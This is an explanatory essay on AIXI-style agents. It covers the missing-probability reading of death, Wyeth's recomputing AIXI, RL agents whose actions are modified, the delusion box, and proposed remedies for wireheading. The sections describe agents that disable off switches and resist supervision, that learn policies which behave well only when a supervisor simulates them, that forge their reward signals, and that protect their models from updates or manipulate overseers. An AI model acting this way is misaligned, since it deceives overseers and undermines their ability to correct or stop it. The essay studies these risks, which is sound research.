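Wyeth and Hutter (2025) read the missing probability differently in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A program that stops printing may just be a predictor with no further predictions to make, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short introduction to the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

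On this view, it is uncertain how to divide the missing 0.1 in the draughts example, so the chance of a central reply could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. The set of all ordinary probability measures that fill the gaps is called a credal set. To choose an action, the agent has to take the whole set into account. Wyeth and Hutter do this with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to one. Here it equals the expected utility under the least favourable member of the set, so the agent picks the policy whose worst case is best.

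If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst way to fill in the missing probability is with futures in which every reward is 0. The value and the agent's behaviour are then the same as if the missing probability is interpreted as death.

The two readings lead to different choices when rewards are negative. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, then under the ignorance reading ten missing steps each count as the worst possible reward, −1, for a total of −10. Living yields −5, so the agent chooses to live. Because the worst case shifts with the rewards, changing all possible rewards by the same amount doesn't affect the agent's preferences, so the shift no longer makes it seek death.

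Pessimism does not always make an agent careful. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time action 2 ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 under the death reading, so the agent should avoid action 2.

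The authors note that the Choquet integral gives action 2 a higher value, because this environment has no reward of 0. The size of the difference matters. The worst continuation now pays 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total, and the value W of always taking action 2 satisfies

W = ½ · (1 + W/2) + ½ · 1

which gives W = 4/3. Action 2 is now the better choice. The agent prepares for the worst life it could go on to have, and if the gap really is death, that is far too optimistic.

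### Utilities for lives that end

Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a utility for each complete history, so the environment need not supply rewards. Under the death reading, the designer has to assign a utility to histories that stop as well as to those that go on forever, so the value of death becomes an explicit choice instead of an unnoticed 0. Adding a constant to the utility of every history, including those that stop, then changes no decision.

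The utility function must be continuous. Roughly, this means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough from the start. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and no other reward. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but never pressing the button earns nothing.

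Continuity requires the penalty for dying to shrink as the agent ages, much as discounted rewards do. A penalty that is equally large at step 10 and step 10 million is not continuous, because stopping would lower a history's value by the same amount however long the history was.

Wyeth and Hutter find one technical advantage in the ignorance reading. For suitable utility functions, a program can approach the value of the best policy from below, which is generally impossible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. But they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that a better-justified form of normalisation might work instead. Solomonoff's normalisation, which they elsewhere call the most common, would make the agent certain that its percepts will never end.

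### What the draughts machine can now expect

If missing probability is read as death, the draughts machine can assign some probability to its percepts ending, but its model of the world still leaves out the computer in the cabinet. The missing probability therefore depends on histories, and it appears wherever a program with substantial weight stops. One program may stop when an anvil fills the camera's view, another after the thousandth percept, and a third when only white men remain on the board. All three count as predictions of death, though only the first is related to damage to the machine.

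Experience does little to help the machine choose between hypotheses about its own end, since it can survive a predicted end but can never observe one. Crushed cameras may teach it to keep away from the anvil, but it learns to expect a black image and a reward of 0 rather than an end to its percepts, which have never stopped.

Percepts can also keep arriving after the machine is damaged. If a jolt shakes the memory board loose, the camera and the referee carry on as before, so an accurate forecast of the percepts has no missing probability, even though the machine makes the wrong move.

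## An AIXI that recomputes its past actions

The draughts machine could still detect a loose memory board afterwards by working out which move it should have played and comparing it with the move that was played. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proposed a version of AIXI that recomputes its past actions in this way. The idea came from a disagreement with Hutter about whether AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head.

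### Souls, pain and electrodes

Hutter has always insisted that treating the agent as separate from the world would not be a problem, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader who had discussed the problem with him gave a fuller account. AIXI would watch its own arm through its camera, much as a person watches their hand while writing, and would build a model of its hardware from what it saw. According to the reader, the model might omit only the part that produces and stores AIXI's actions.

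The comparison leaves out pain. When Wyeth reported Hutter's view on LessWrong, one reader objected that believers in souls had a strong instinct to avoid injury, whatever they thought about their minds. Another noted that people who cannot feel pain do blind themselves, lose limbs to infected sores and die jumping off roofs. Wyeth replied that sensors could lower the reward whenever the machine's body is at risk. AIXI would not need to be told what its body is, and the sensors would always be present, unlike Xia's teacher.

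Wyeth's own doubt was about what Hutter's self-model might omit. People have put electrodes into brains, seen behaviour change, and concluded that thinking is physical. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could make the same discovery. He and Hutter disagreed for some time before they realized they had been assuming different rules for what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

### After an action AIXI did not choose

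If AIXI is defined simply as the policy with the highest expected reward, the definition covers only the histories that this policy can produce. For example, if AIXI would always move left, the definition doesn't specify what it does after moving right. But a real machine with this policy could still move right if somebody interfered with its processor. Wyeth calls this action corruption, meaning that the machine carries out an action other than the one its policy chose.

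One way to extend the definition is to record the actions the machine carried out and choose the best next action given that record. The recursion for V(h) does this if h can be any history. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The new player has learned about the game from the friend's bad moves, but can't infer anything about its rules from the fact that the moves were bad.

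Wyeth's alternative ignores the record. At each step the agent takes its stored percepts and works out, from the beginning, what AIXI would have done. If π is AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties, the recomputed actions are

a*₁ = π(empty history)

a*₂ = π(a*₁e₁)

a*₃ = π(a*₁e₁a*₂e₂)

and so on. The agent then chooses its next action as if a*₁, a*₂, … were the actions it had taken. The two agents can be called the recording AIXI and the recomputing AIXI. They behave identically as long as nobody interferes. Recomputing takes roughly t times as long at step t, but Wyeth argues that it makes AIXI no harder to approximate in principle.

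### A lamp and a surgeon

In a simple game, moving an arm left gives a reward of 1 and moving it right gives 0. Before each move, the machine sees whether a lamp is on. Whenever the lamp is on, a surgeon uses an electrode to flip the machine's choice before the machine records it. Both agents have already learned, with the lamp off, that moving left gives a reward of 1.

| Lamp | Choice | Arm's movement | Reward | Action in the recording AIXI's history | Action in the recomputing AIXI's history |
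|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Left | Left | 1 | Left | Left |
| On | Left | Right | 0 | Right | Left |
| On | Right | Left | 1 | Left | Right |

When the lamp is on and the recording AIXI chooses left, its history shows a move to the right and a reward of 0, as it expected for that move. It appears to have moved right for no reason, but AIXI's hypotheses assign no probability to actions, so the move does not count for or against any of them. It therefore keeps choosing left, and if the lamp is on half the time, it earns an average of 0.5 per round forever.

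The recomputing AIXI works out that it chose left and received nothing, so it concludes that the lamp affects the rewards, perhaps by swapping them or by cancelling both. Either way, left gives the minimum reward when the lamp is on, so AIXI loses nothing by trying right. The surgeon flips that choice to left, and AIXI receives 1. From then on it chooses right whenever the lamp is on, and it receives 1 in nearly every round.

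The agents differ only because the surgeon acts before the machine writes its record. If the electrode were on the cable between the processor and the arm, the record would contain the machine's real choices. The recording AIXI would then treat the flip as one of the rules of the game and learn it too.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth's theorem covers any environment μ and many kinds of interference. Let f(a′ᵢ | aᵢ, past) be the probability that the machine carries out a′ᵢ when its policy chose aᵢ, where "past" means the earlier percepts and the actions that the machine carried out. In the lamp game, f gives probability 1 to "right" when the choice is "left" and the lamp is on. Now build a new environment, μ_f, by moving the interference into the world:

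μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ over a′₁…a′ₜ of μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) · f(a′₁ | a₁, past) · … · f(a′ₜ | aₜ, past)

For the lamp game, μ_f is a game with no surgeon, in which left pays 1 when the lamp is off and right pays 1 when it is on. The theorem is the equation

Σ over a′₁…a′ₜ of μ^(f∘off)(a′₁e₁…a′ₜeₜ) = μ_f^AIXI(a*₁e₁…a*ₜeₜ)

The superscript "f∘off" marks the recomputing AIXI with its actions corrupted by f, and "AIXI" marks ordinary AIXI without interference. In words, the recomputing AIXI under interference receives any given series of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI that plays the altered game undisturbed, so its expected reward is also the same.

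The proof starts from the probability of a particular series of executed actions and percepts, which is μ's probability for the percepts multiplied at each step by the probability that the machine carries out a′ᵢ. The recomputing AIXI looks only at percepts, so it chooses a*ᵢ at step i whatever the surgeon did earlier, and the machine carries out a′ᵢ with probability f(a′ᵢ | a*ᵢ, past). Summing over all possible executed actions gives the definition of μ_f with a* as the chosen actions. The argument fails for the recording AIXI because its choices depend on what the surgeon did and so differ from one term of the sum to the next.

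Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that the recomputing AIXI handles computable corruption optimally. The corruption has to be computable because otherwise μ_f may lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class, in which case AIXI could not learn it. The recomputing AIXI is also optimal only in the weak sense that AIXI itself is. The proof works for any deterministic policy, so a bad policy that recomputes its actions does as badly under interference as it would in the altered game.

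The theorem can help with the loose memory board. Suppose that advancing a man shakes the board loose and that the machine, not knowing the opponent's reply, always advances again. A technician refits the board before the next game, with every percept intact. Whenever the opponent had replied at the edge, the recomputing machine works out that it should have exchanged, but the result it sees fits a second advance. After enough games, it will give most of its weight to a world in which one advance forces another. If each game starts with the same odds on the opponent, advancing is then worth 0.74 and exchanging 0.75, so the machine exchanges.

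### From harmless surgery to the anvil

The machine survives the damage in the lamp game. Wyeth suggests that engineers could use experience of such damage to teach AIXI about damage it wouldn't survive. Before giving the machine powerful limbs, they would show it plenty of data about the world and interfere with its processor in small, reversible ways. For example, a weak magnet might flip one choice in ten, a stronger magnet might flip half, and heat might freeze the arm for a minute.

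Each of these effects follows from physics, so a program that already contains the physics of the room needs few extra bits to describe them. With the same short addition, the program would predict that an anvil on the cabinet permanently stops the machine's choices from controlling the arm. As with the crushed cameras, a program that predicts otherwise needs an exception and gets less weight. So if good moves earn a reward and a motionless arm earns nothing, the machine leaves the anvil alone, even though none of its hypotheses contains the calculation that the anvil would end. LessWrong's *anvil problem* entry now includes the claim that a careful redefinition of this kind may patch the problem in practice.

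AIXI might even run such a test itself. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* imagined that AIXI notices a large computer whose outputs always match its own actions. It could make a trivial change to the computer when nothing was at stake and see whether its actions changed too. The recording AIXI would learn nothing, since its record would change along with its arm, but the recomputing AIXI would find a difference between what it should have done and what it saw itself do.

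To do this, the machine must be able to see its own actions. Wyeth adds a corollary for the case where the percepts contain an image of every action, so the machine can read off exactly what it did. Without such an image in the lamp game, the hypotheses "the lamp swaps the payments" and "the lamp swaps my movements" predict the same rewards. The machine can then play perfectly without learning which is true, even though only the second would help it learn about anvils.

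Wyeth thinks people are closer to the recomputing AIXI. We hear our own words and see our hands move, but these are percepts. In experiments, observers have predicted some decisions before the person was aware of having made them, which suggests to him that we reconstruct our past choices instead of remembering them. He admits the argument is far from rigorous. He also considers dropping the internal choices and predicting the visible actions instead. This idea is close to Self-AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment.

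### Would the machine decide that its choices are useless?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AIXI that learned enough physics would discover the computer it runs on and conclude that the computer, rather than its own choices, moves the arm. Its choices would then seem to have no effect, and it would base its decisions on far-fetched hypotheses in which they did.

Wyeth replies that AIXI's environments receive the chosen action as a free input. A program that passes this input to the arm needs very few bits, whereas a program that derives the same movement from the physics of the processor would have to reproduce AIXI's calculation, which no program in its class can do. Normally, the free input predicts the arm's movements better. During surgery it stops predicting them, and the physical explanation gains weight. Wyeth concludes that the recomputing AIXI believes it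 has free will exactly when it does.

He adds that hypotheses in which choices make no difference cancel out, because they add the same expected reward to every action. This is true, but it doesn't answer Christiano by itself, because the decision then depends on the remaining hypotheses, which might be the wild ones. The answer also needs Wyeth's point about the free input, which explains why an ordinary hypothesis has enough weight to determine the decision.

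### Where the argument could fail

The theorem assumes that the machine always recomputes its past actions correctly from a complete set of percepts. This assumption holds if a surgeon leaves the room, but not if the processor is permanently damaged, because the machine would have to check its past actions with the same faulty circuits. The recomputing AIXI can learn from temporary damage and apply what it learns to permanent damage, but it may not be able to diagnose permanent damage once it has happened.

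Whether the machine learns to avoid losing control also depends on how it earns its reward. If a careless referee gives it a reward of 1 at every step whether or not the arm moves, the machine learns from the surgery that a motionless arm does not reduce its reward.

Wyeth considers his argument solid only for a very good approximation of AIXI. A poor approximation makes mistakes. If engineers later give it a faster processor, it will recompute its past actions, find better ones, and perhaps treat its old errors as corruption. It might then infer that more computing power reduces corruption and try to get more. That would give AIXI a motive for self-improvement, which its original definition lacks, but it could also lead a machine to seize other people's computers. Wyeth could not prove that this would happen, because successive approximations may not converge smoothly. A reader added that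 a machine can predict the effects of losing computing power more easily than those of gaining it, and Wyeth agreed that the question was open.

Engineers have to supervise the machine until it has learned enough to protect itself. Wyeth also suspects that the machine can learn about its physical nature only from interference that affects its performance, and that seeing other computers might never lead it to consider that it is part of the universe. He is unsure whether this would matter in practice.

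### Learners whose actions somebody else modifies

Ordinary reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error, face the same choice about which action to learn from. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied this choice in a Markov decision process, the standard model for such learners. The learner sees the current state, and its action determines the reward and the probability of each next state. Later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt add a rule, P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the learner carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The rule can describe a supervisor who overrides the learner, a worn motor or damage to the learner itself. It can also depend on what the policy would do in other states.

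Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows from carrying out a in s. After the learner has carried out a, received reward R and arrived in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

R + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The update credits the action that the learner carried out and assumes that it will be free to take the best action next. The rule P appears nowhere in it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values for the unmodified problem, provided that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. In the lamp game, it would go on choosing left with the lamp on, like the recording AIXI.

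Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. If the learner draws that action from its own policy ("virtual Sarsa"), it ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. If it uses the action it actually takes next ("empirical Sarsa"), it accounts for future modifications but not for the one affecting its current choice. It would still choose left under the lamp, but it would avoid a room with a lamp. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that earn more reward, so they account for every modification and would learn to choose right under the lamp.

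Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The learner chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. In simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Whenever the learner enters reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated learner exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort, for a reward of -3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in every one of its 100 runs. The averages in the table follow from these rewards.

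| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by producing a policy that behaves well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

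Two other environments show that neither kind of learner is always safer. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner from reaching its goal unless the learner first disables an off switch. In the other, the learner can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions are then random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

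Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases if they control which action the learner observes. If Q-learning observes the action it chose, before the whisky changed it, it treats drunkenness as part of the world and learns to avoid it. This works only when the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

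The recomputing AIXI always learns from the action it chose, which protects it from the anvil but also gives it a reason to resist supervision. By Wyeth's theorem, it treats a supervisor's override as part of how its environment works, and it would disable the off switch if that brought more reward. The recording AIXI would leave the switch alone, because it plans as if it will carry out all its later choices. A designer could combine the two by having the machine use recorded actions when a supervisor overrides it and recomputed actions otherwise, but would then have to specify which interventions count as supervision and which as damage.

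## The delusion box, where an agent controls its own input

AIXI can represent input tampering, as when the draughts machine's arm reaches the referee's button. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) described such tampering in a general form and asked which kinds of agent would do it. In the first half of their paper, the agent's code is fixed, but the agent can program a device, which they call a delusion box, that sits between the world and its sensors.

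### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and the box. Each action has two parts, a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, such as a draughts move. The inner environment responds with an observation oᵉ, which includes the reward. The box applies d to it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

The function d maps observations to observations, and the agent chooses a new d at every step. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access to d.

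On the draughts table, the box could be a programmable converter that connects the camera and the reward cable to the cabinet. The machine might program it to pass on the picture and replace the reward number with 1.

A learning agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Only some of its hypotheses include a delusion box, and P(DB) is the total probability of those hypotheses. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make P(DB) high enough for their arguments to hold.

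### Four agents and what they do with it

Their agents all plan with a recursion like AIXI's, using some prior ρ over programs. They differ in the utility they assign to a history and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equal for the next m steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
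| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for the next m steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which is higher the less probable the history was | Only the step m steps ahead |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent whose prior depends on program length.

The reward-seeking agent can set the box to report 1 at every step. Let p stand for P(DB), and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p × 1 per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, even if worlds without a box always pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

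p > p × r̄ + (1 − p), or p > 1/(2 − r̄)

This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The machine gets no second chance with an anvil, but it can try the box for one step and see what happens. Suppose that 1,000 steps remain, ordinary play yields r̄ whether or not there is a box, a failed attempt forfeits one step's reward, and one attempt shows whether there is a box. Trying the box is then worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

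| Average reward r̄ without the box | Ring and Orseau's condition: P(DB) above | With a one-step trial: P(DB) above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.009 |

An agent that already earns 0.9 per step would try the box if it thought there was a one per cent chance that the box existed.

The goal-seeking agent has less to gain from the box because it can reach its goal only once, but the box can get it there sooner. If the goal takes n forged observations to meet with the box and l steps to reach without it, the agent will use the box when P(DB) exceeds 2^(n−l), and may use it at lower probabilities. For example, if the draughts machine's goal is to see a won position, one forged picture is enough. If winning without the box would take ten steps, the threshold is 2^(−9), or about 0.002.

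The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to make its observations easy to predict. A good predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q, so it makes many errors when the environment is complicated. The environments with a box have more prior weight as a group than the true one has alone, so the agent makes fewer errors before discovering that a box exists than before learning how the inner world works. It can then set the box to show the same picture forever and predict every observation correctly.

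The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. When it programs the box's output itself, it observes the same thing in every environment with a box, so only observations from the inner environment can distinguish between them. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box. They argue this only for a version that knows its true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

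"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" recommends the knowledge-seeking agent as perhaps the best suited to the real world. This agent avoids the delusion box because it has no task that a forged observation could appear to complete, but having no task also makes it little use for playing draughts. It might prefer watching the referee toss coins to playing, since it seeks improbable histories and each toss halves the probability of its history.

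Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) contains a lemma for the reward-seeking case. "Wireheading" is the usual name for this behaviour, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. The lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that honest work earns less than some fixed amount below 1, and that a tampering action is available in every state and always produces an observed reward of 1. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy always tampers. The lemma doesn't cover a task that already gives the maximum reward, or a referee who unplugs the converter when he notices what the machine is doing.

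### Why the agent needs no model of itself

None of these arguments requires the agent to represent its own computation, because the box is part of the environment and a program in AIXI's class can describe it like any other device. For Alexei, the video-game player, the box would be a menu inside the game that sets the score on his screen. He could find and use the menu without thinking about what his brain is made of.

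A Cartesian agent can therefore take over its input even though it cannot represent damage to its processor. More self-knowledge would not prevent this, because an agent that understood its own hardware perfectly would still receive a higher reward from the box. A software demonstration in *AIXIjs* is designed to illustrate the same choice, and its text describes wireheading as almost by definition the most rational course for an agent that maximises reward. Self-knowledge does give the agent a reason to protect its code. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite that code in the second half of their paper, the reward-seeking agent comes to behave like one whose only aim is survival.

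How much an agent loses by tampering depends on what else passes through the channel. The draughts machine can falsify the number on the cable and still see the real board. If a program calculated the reward from the camera's picture, the machine would have to forge the picture, and could no longer see the game. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that calculating the reward from the agent's own observations weakens the incentive to tamper, since the agent may need the information in them. Some incentive remains, because a machine whose forged picture earns the maximum reward for ever has little need to see the real board.

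Any remedy has to assume something about how the reward channel can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that if every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. In its example, a robot receives high rewards for standing in a shower. It may suspect that these rewards are corrupt and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one, and the reward for showering accurate. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later based an argument on a related ambiguity, between the task and the device that reports on it. The two best-known replies to the delusion box differ mainly in what the designer must know beforehand.

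### Hibbard's utility on a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, began from his own motives. He cares whether his dogs are happy, and when they are out of sight he consults his idea of where they are and what they are doing, not what he currently sees. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), he proposed that an agent should do the same in two steps. It first finds the program q that best explains its history, the one with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q). Then it calculates utility from the program's internal states:

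u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of those internal states, and u_q is the utility the designer assigns to h and z together. The agent averages this utility over the states it cannot see.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps, then resets at random. The agent guesses the next position and gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches the switch. It normally sees the switch, but it can set its own observation to any value.

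| What utility depends on | Use of the box | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| The switch in the agent's model | Off | 0.875 |
| The switch in the agent's model | Always on | 0.5 |
| What the agent sees | Set to match each guess | 1 |

With the box off, the agent is certain of three guesses in four and right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. With the box always on, it has to guess blindly. The bottom row, which is not in Hibbard's paper, applies the same rules to an agent that compares its guess with its observation, and this agent has a strong incentive to use the box.

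The reply works only if the agent's model represents the switch separately from how the switch appears in its observations. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training period to learn about its environment before it starts using its final utility function. During training, the agent can turn the box on for a step or two and then off again, and the observation will return to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the best program contains a separate variable for the switch.

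Hibbard's utility is still a function of the history, and Wyeth and Hutter count it among the cases their general version of AIXI covers. But the history includes actions, so the model can reflect that the agent programmed the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent evaluates only its observations, so a forged picture of a won game counts as much as a real one.

The proposal removes the agent's reason to deceive itself, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid self-deception only when accurate observations are useful. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world. This is partly true in his own example, where the agent needs to see the switch only once after each change and could leave the box on for the other three steps without losing utility. That is harmless unless the model is slightly wrong, in which case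 the agent has stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it.

A harder problem is how to state the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer has to describe something, such as "a won game", and rely on the agent to match the description to a variable in the model it learns. Hibbard acknowledges that this cannot work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what there is to describe. For AIXI, it is a strong assumption that a matching variable exists, because a program can reproduce every percept without containing any variable that stands for a won game.

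In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepted that the agent needs an accurate model but argued that an agent without one would have simpler problems. His example was that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because a machine that attaches "won game" to the wrong variable may play for years, recording full utility and receiving no sign of the error.

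The box itself may be that wrong variable. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent whose utility is the number its sensor reports. This utility depends on the state of the world, because the sensor is part of the world, but the agent would still set the sensor to 1. They show that the incentive to do this disappears if the utility ignores the sensor's state. Hibbard told them that his functions were different in spirit, and his examples do attach utility to variables that the box cannot alter. But in general the designer must ensure this, which requires knowing which parts of the learned model describe the world and which describe the channel.

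Everitt, Hutter and colleagues found that if the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, the reward function must also keep reading those beliefs correctly as the agent learns. Suppose the beliefs are a list of numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means "probably won". After further training, the agent might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then favour losing. If the agent foresees this, it may try to protect its present model from being updated. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent plan as though its current model will choose all its later actions. The reward function must still read the beliefs correctly, and accurate observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. In their test world, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, but it starts with a clear view and can always clear the lens again, so it is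 useful for its model to keep track of the real diamonds.

### Reward as evidence about an unknown goal

Under Hibbard's approach, the referee can no longer just press a button to reward a win, because a won game has to be defined in the machine's own terms. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep the reward button. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know its true utility function. It starts with a prior C(u) over the candidates and treats each reward as evidence about which is right. A reward of 1 in state s eliminates every candidate that gives s a different value.

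Everitt and Hutter prove that with this change alone, the agent would choose the same actions as an ordinary reward-seeking agent. After a reward of r, the only candidates left are those that give the state a value of r, so the agent's expected utility is exactly r.

In their chess example, the agent considers two candidate utility functions, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both give 0 to a neutral position, but the first gives −1 to a loss and the second gives +1. The agent can control both the position and its own reward sensor. If it loses on purpose and sets the sensor to 1, it takes the forged reward as proof that its principal wanted it to lose, and becomes certain that it has done well.

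Everitt and Hutter therefore add a constraint based on two forecasts. B(r | s) is the agent's forecast of the reward it will see in state s, taking into account anything it has done to its sensors. C(r | s) is the forecast it gets by averaging over the candidate utility functions, as if the sensors were honest. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action might lead.

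| Action | B, the reward it expects to see | C, the honest forecast | Allowed? | Value without the constraint | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, leave the sensor alone | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, leave the sensor alone | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, set the sensor to 1 | +1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | No | 1 | −1/3 |

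The constraint keeps the agent neutral; without it, the agent loses and forges the reward. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor, because the mismatch between the forecasts reveals them.

Everitt and Hutter prove that for the constrained agent, the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing it. The proof works because, under the constraint, the belief the agent expects to hold about the utility function after seeing the reward equals the belief it held before. The actual reward can still change that belief. In the paper's comparison, deciding to look in the fridge should not make you believe there is milk, but seeing milk should. The principle is adapted from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which studies agents that manipulate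 the process by which they learn their values.

They also tested a small version with five inner states, four sensor settings and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent never had an incentive to do so, and under most parameter settings the constraint allowed it only states in which the sensor was accurate.

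### What the prior has to contain

For the constraint to work, the designer must choose a prior C that agrees with B wherever the sensors are accurate. Otherwise the agent will reject actions that keep the sensors accurate or accept actions that distort them. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B using a few states where the designer knows the sensors are accurate, and two such states were enough in their small test. They leave open what to do when no prior over the candidates matches B exactly.

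The prior must also give little weight to the utility function "whatever my sensor reports". This function matches every reward the agent will ever see, genuine or forged, so experience can never rule it out. A designer could allow only utility functions that ignore the sensor, but would then need to know which parts of the agent's model describe the sensor, as with Hibbard's proposal.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. If a loose contact turned the referee's 1 into a 0, the draughts machine could take the 0 as evidence that winning was worthless. Everitt and colleagues make this point more generally about agents that learn their goals directly. Such an agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from its data how the feedback relates to that reward, and the designer has to supply the relation.

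Even a correct relation protects only against false reports. The machine might instead manipulate the referee until anything it did pleased him. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposed a utility function that judges later outcomes by the values people held earlier, so that the agent would gain nothing by changing their minds. This requires the agent to model people's values as well as the state of the board.

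The proof in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* covers one action followed by one reward, and it assumes that at least one action satisfies the constraint. That assumption would probably fail for AIXI. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including those in which an ordinary draughts move jams the sensor at 1. The constraint applies to every state with a probability above zero, however small, so it could forbid every move. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the two forecasts could instead match on average, or only approximately, and whether both could come from priors based on program length, but they answer neither question.

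## Two readings of a reward signal, as the task or as the device that reports it

Everitt and Hutter's constraint requires a designer who can name some states in which the sensors are accurate. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what an agent would conclude if it had to work out for itself what its reward is about. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may decide that sending the reward is what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

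### A box, a camera and six assumptions

AI safety researcher Michael Cohen explains the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

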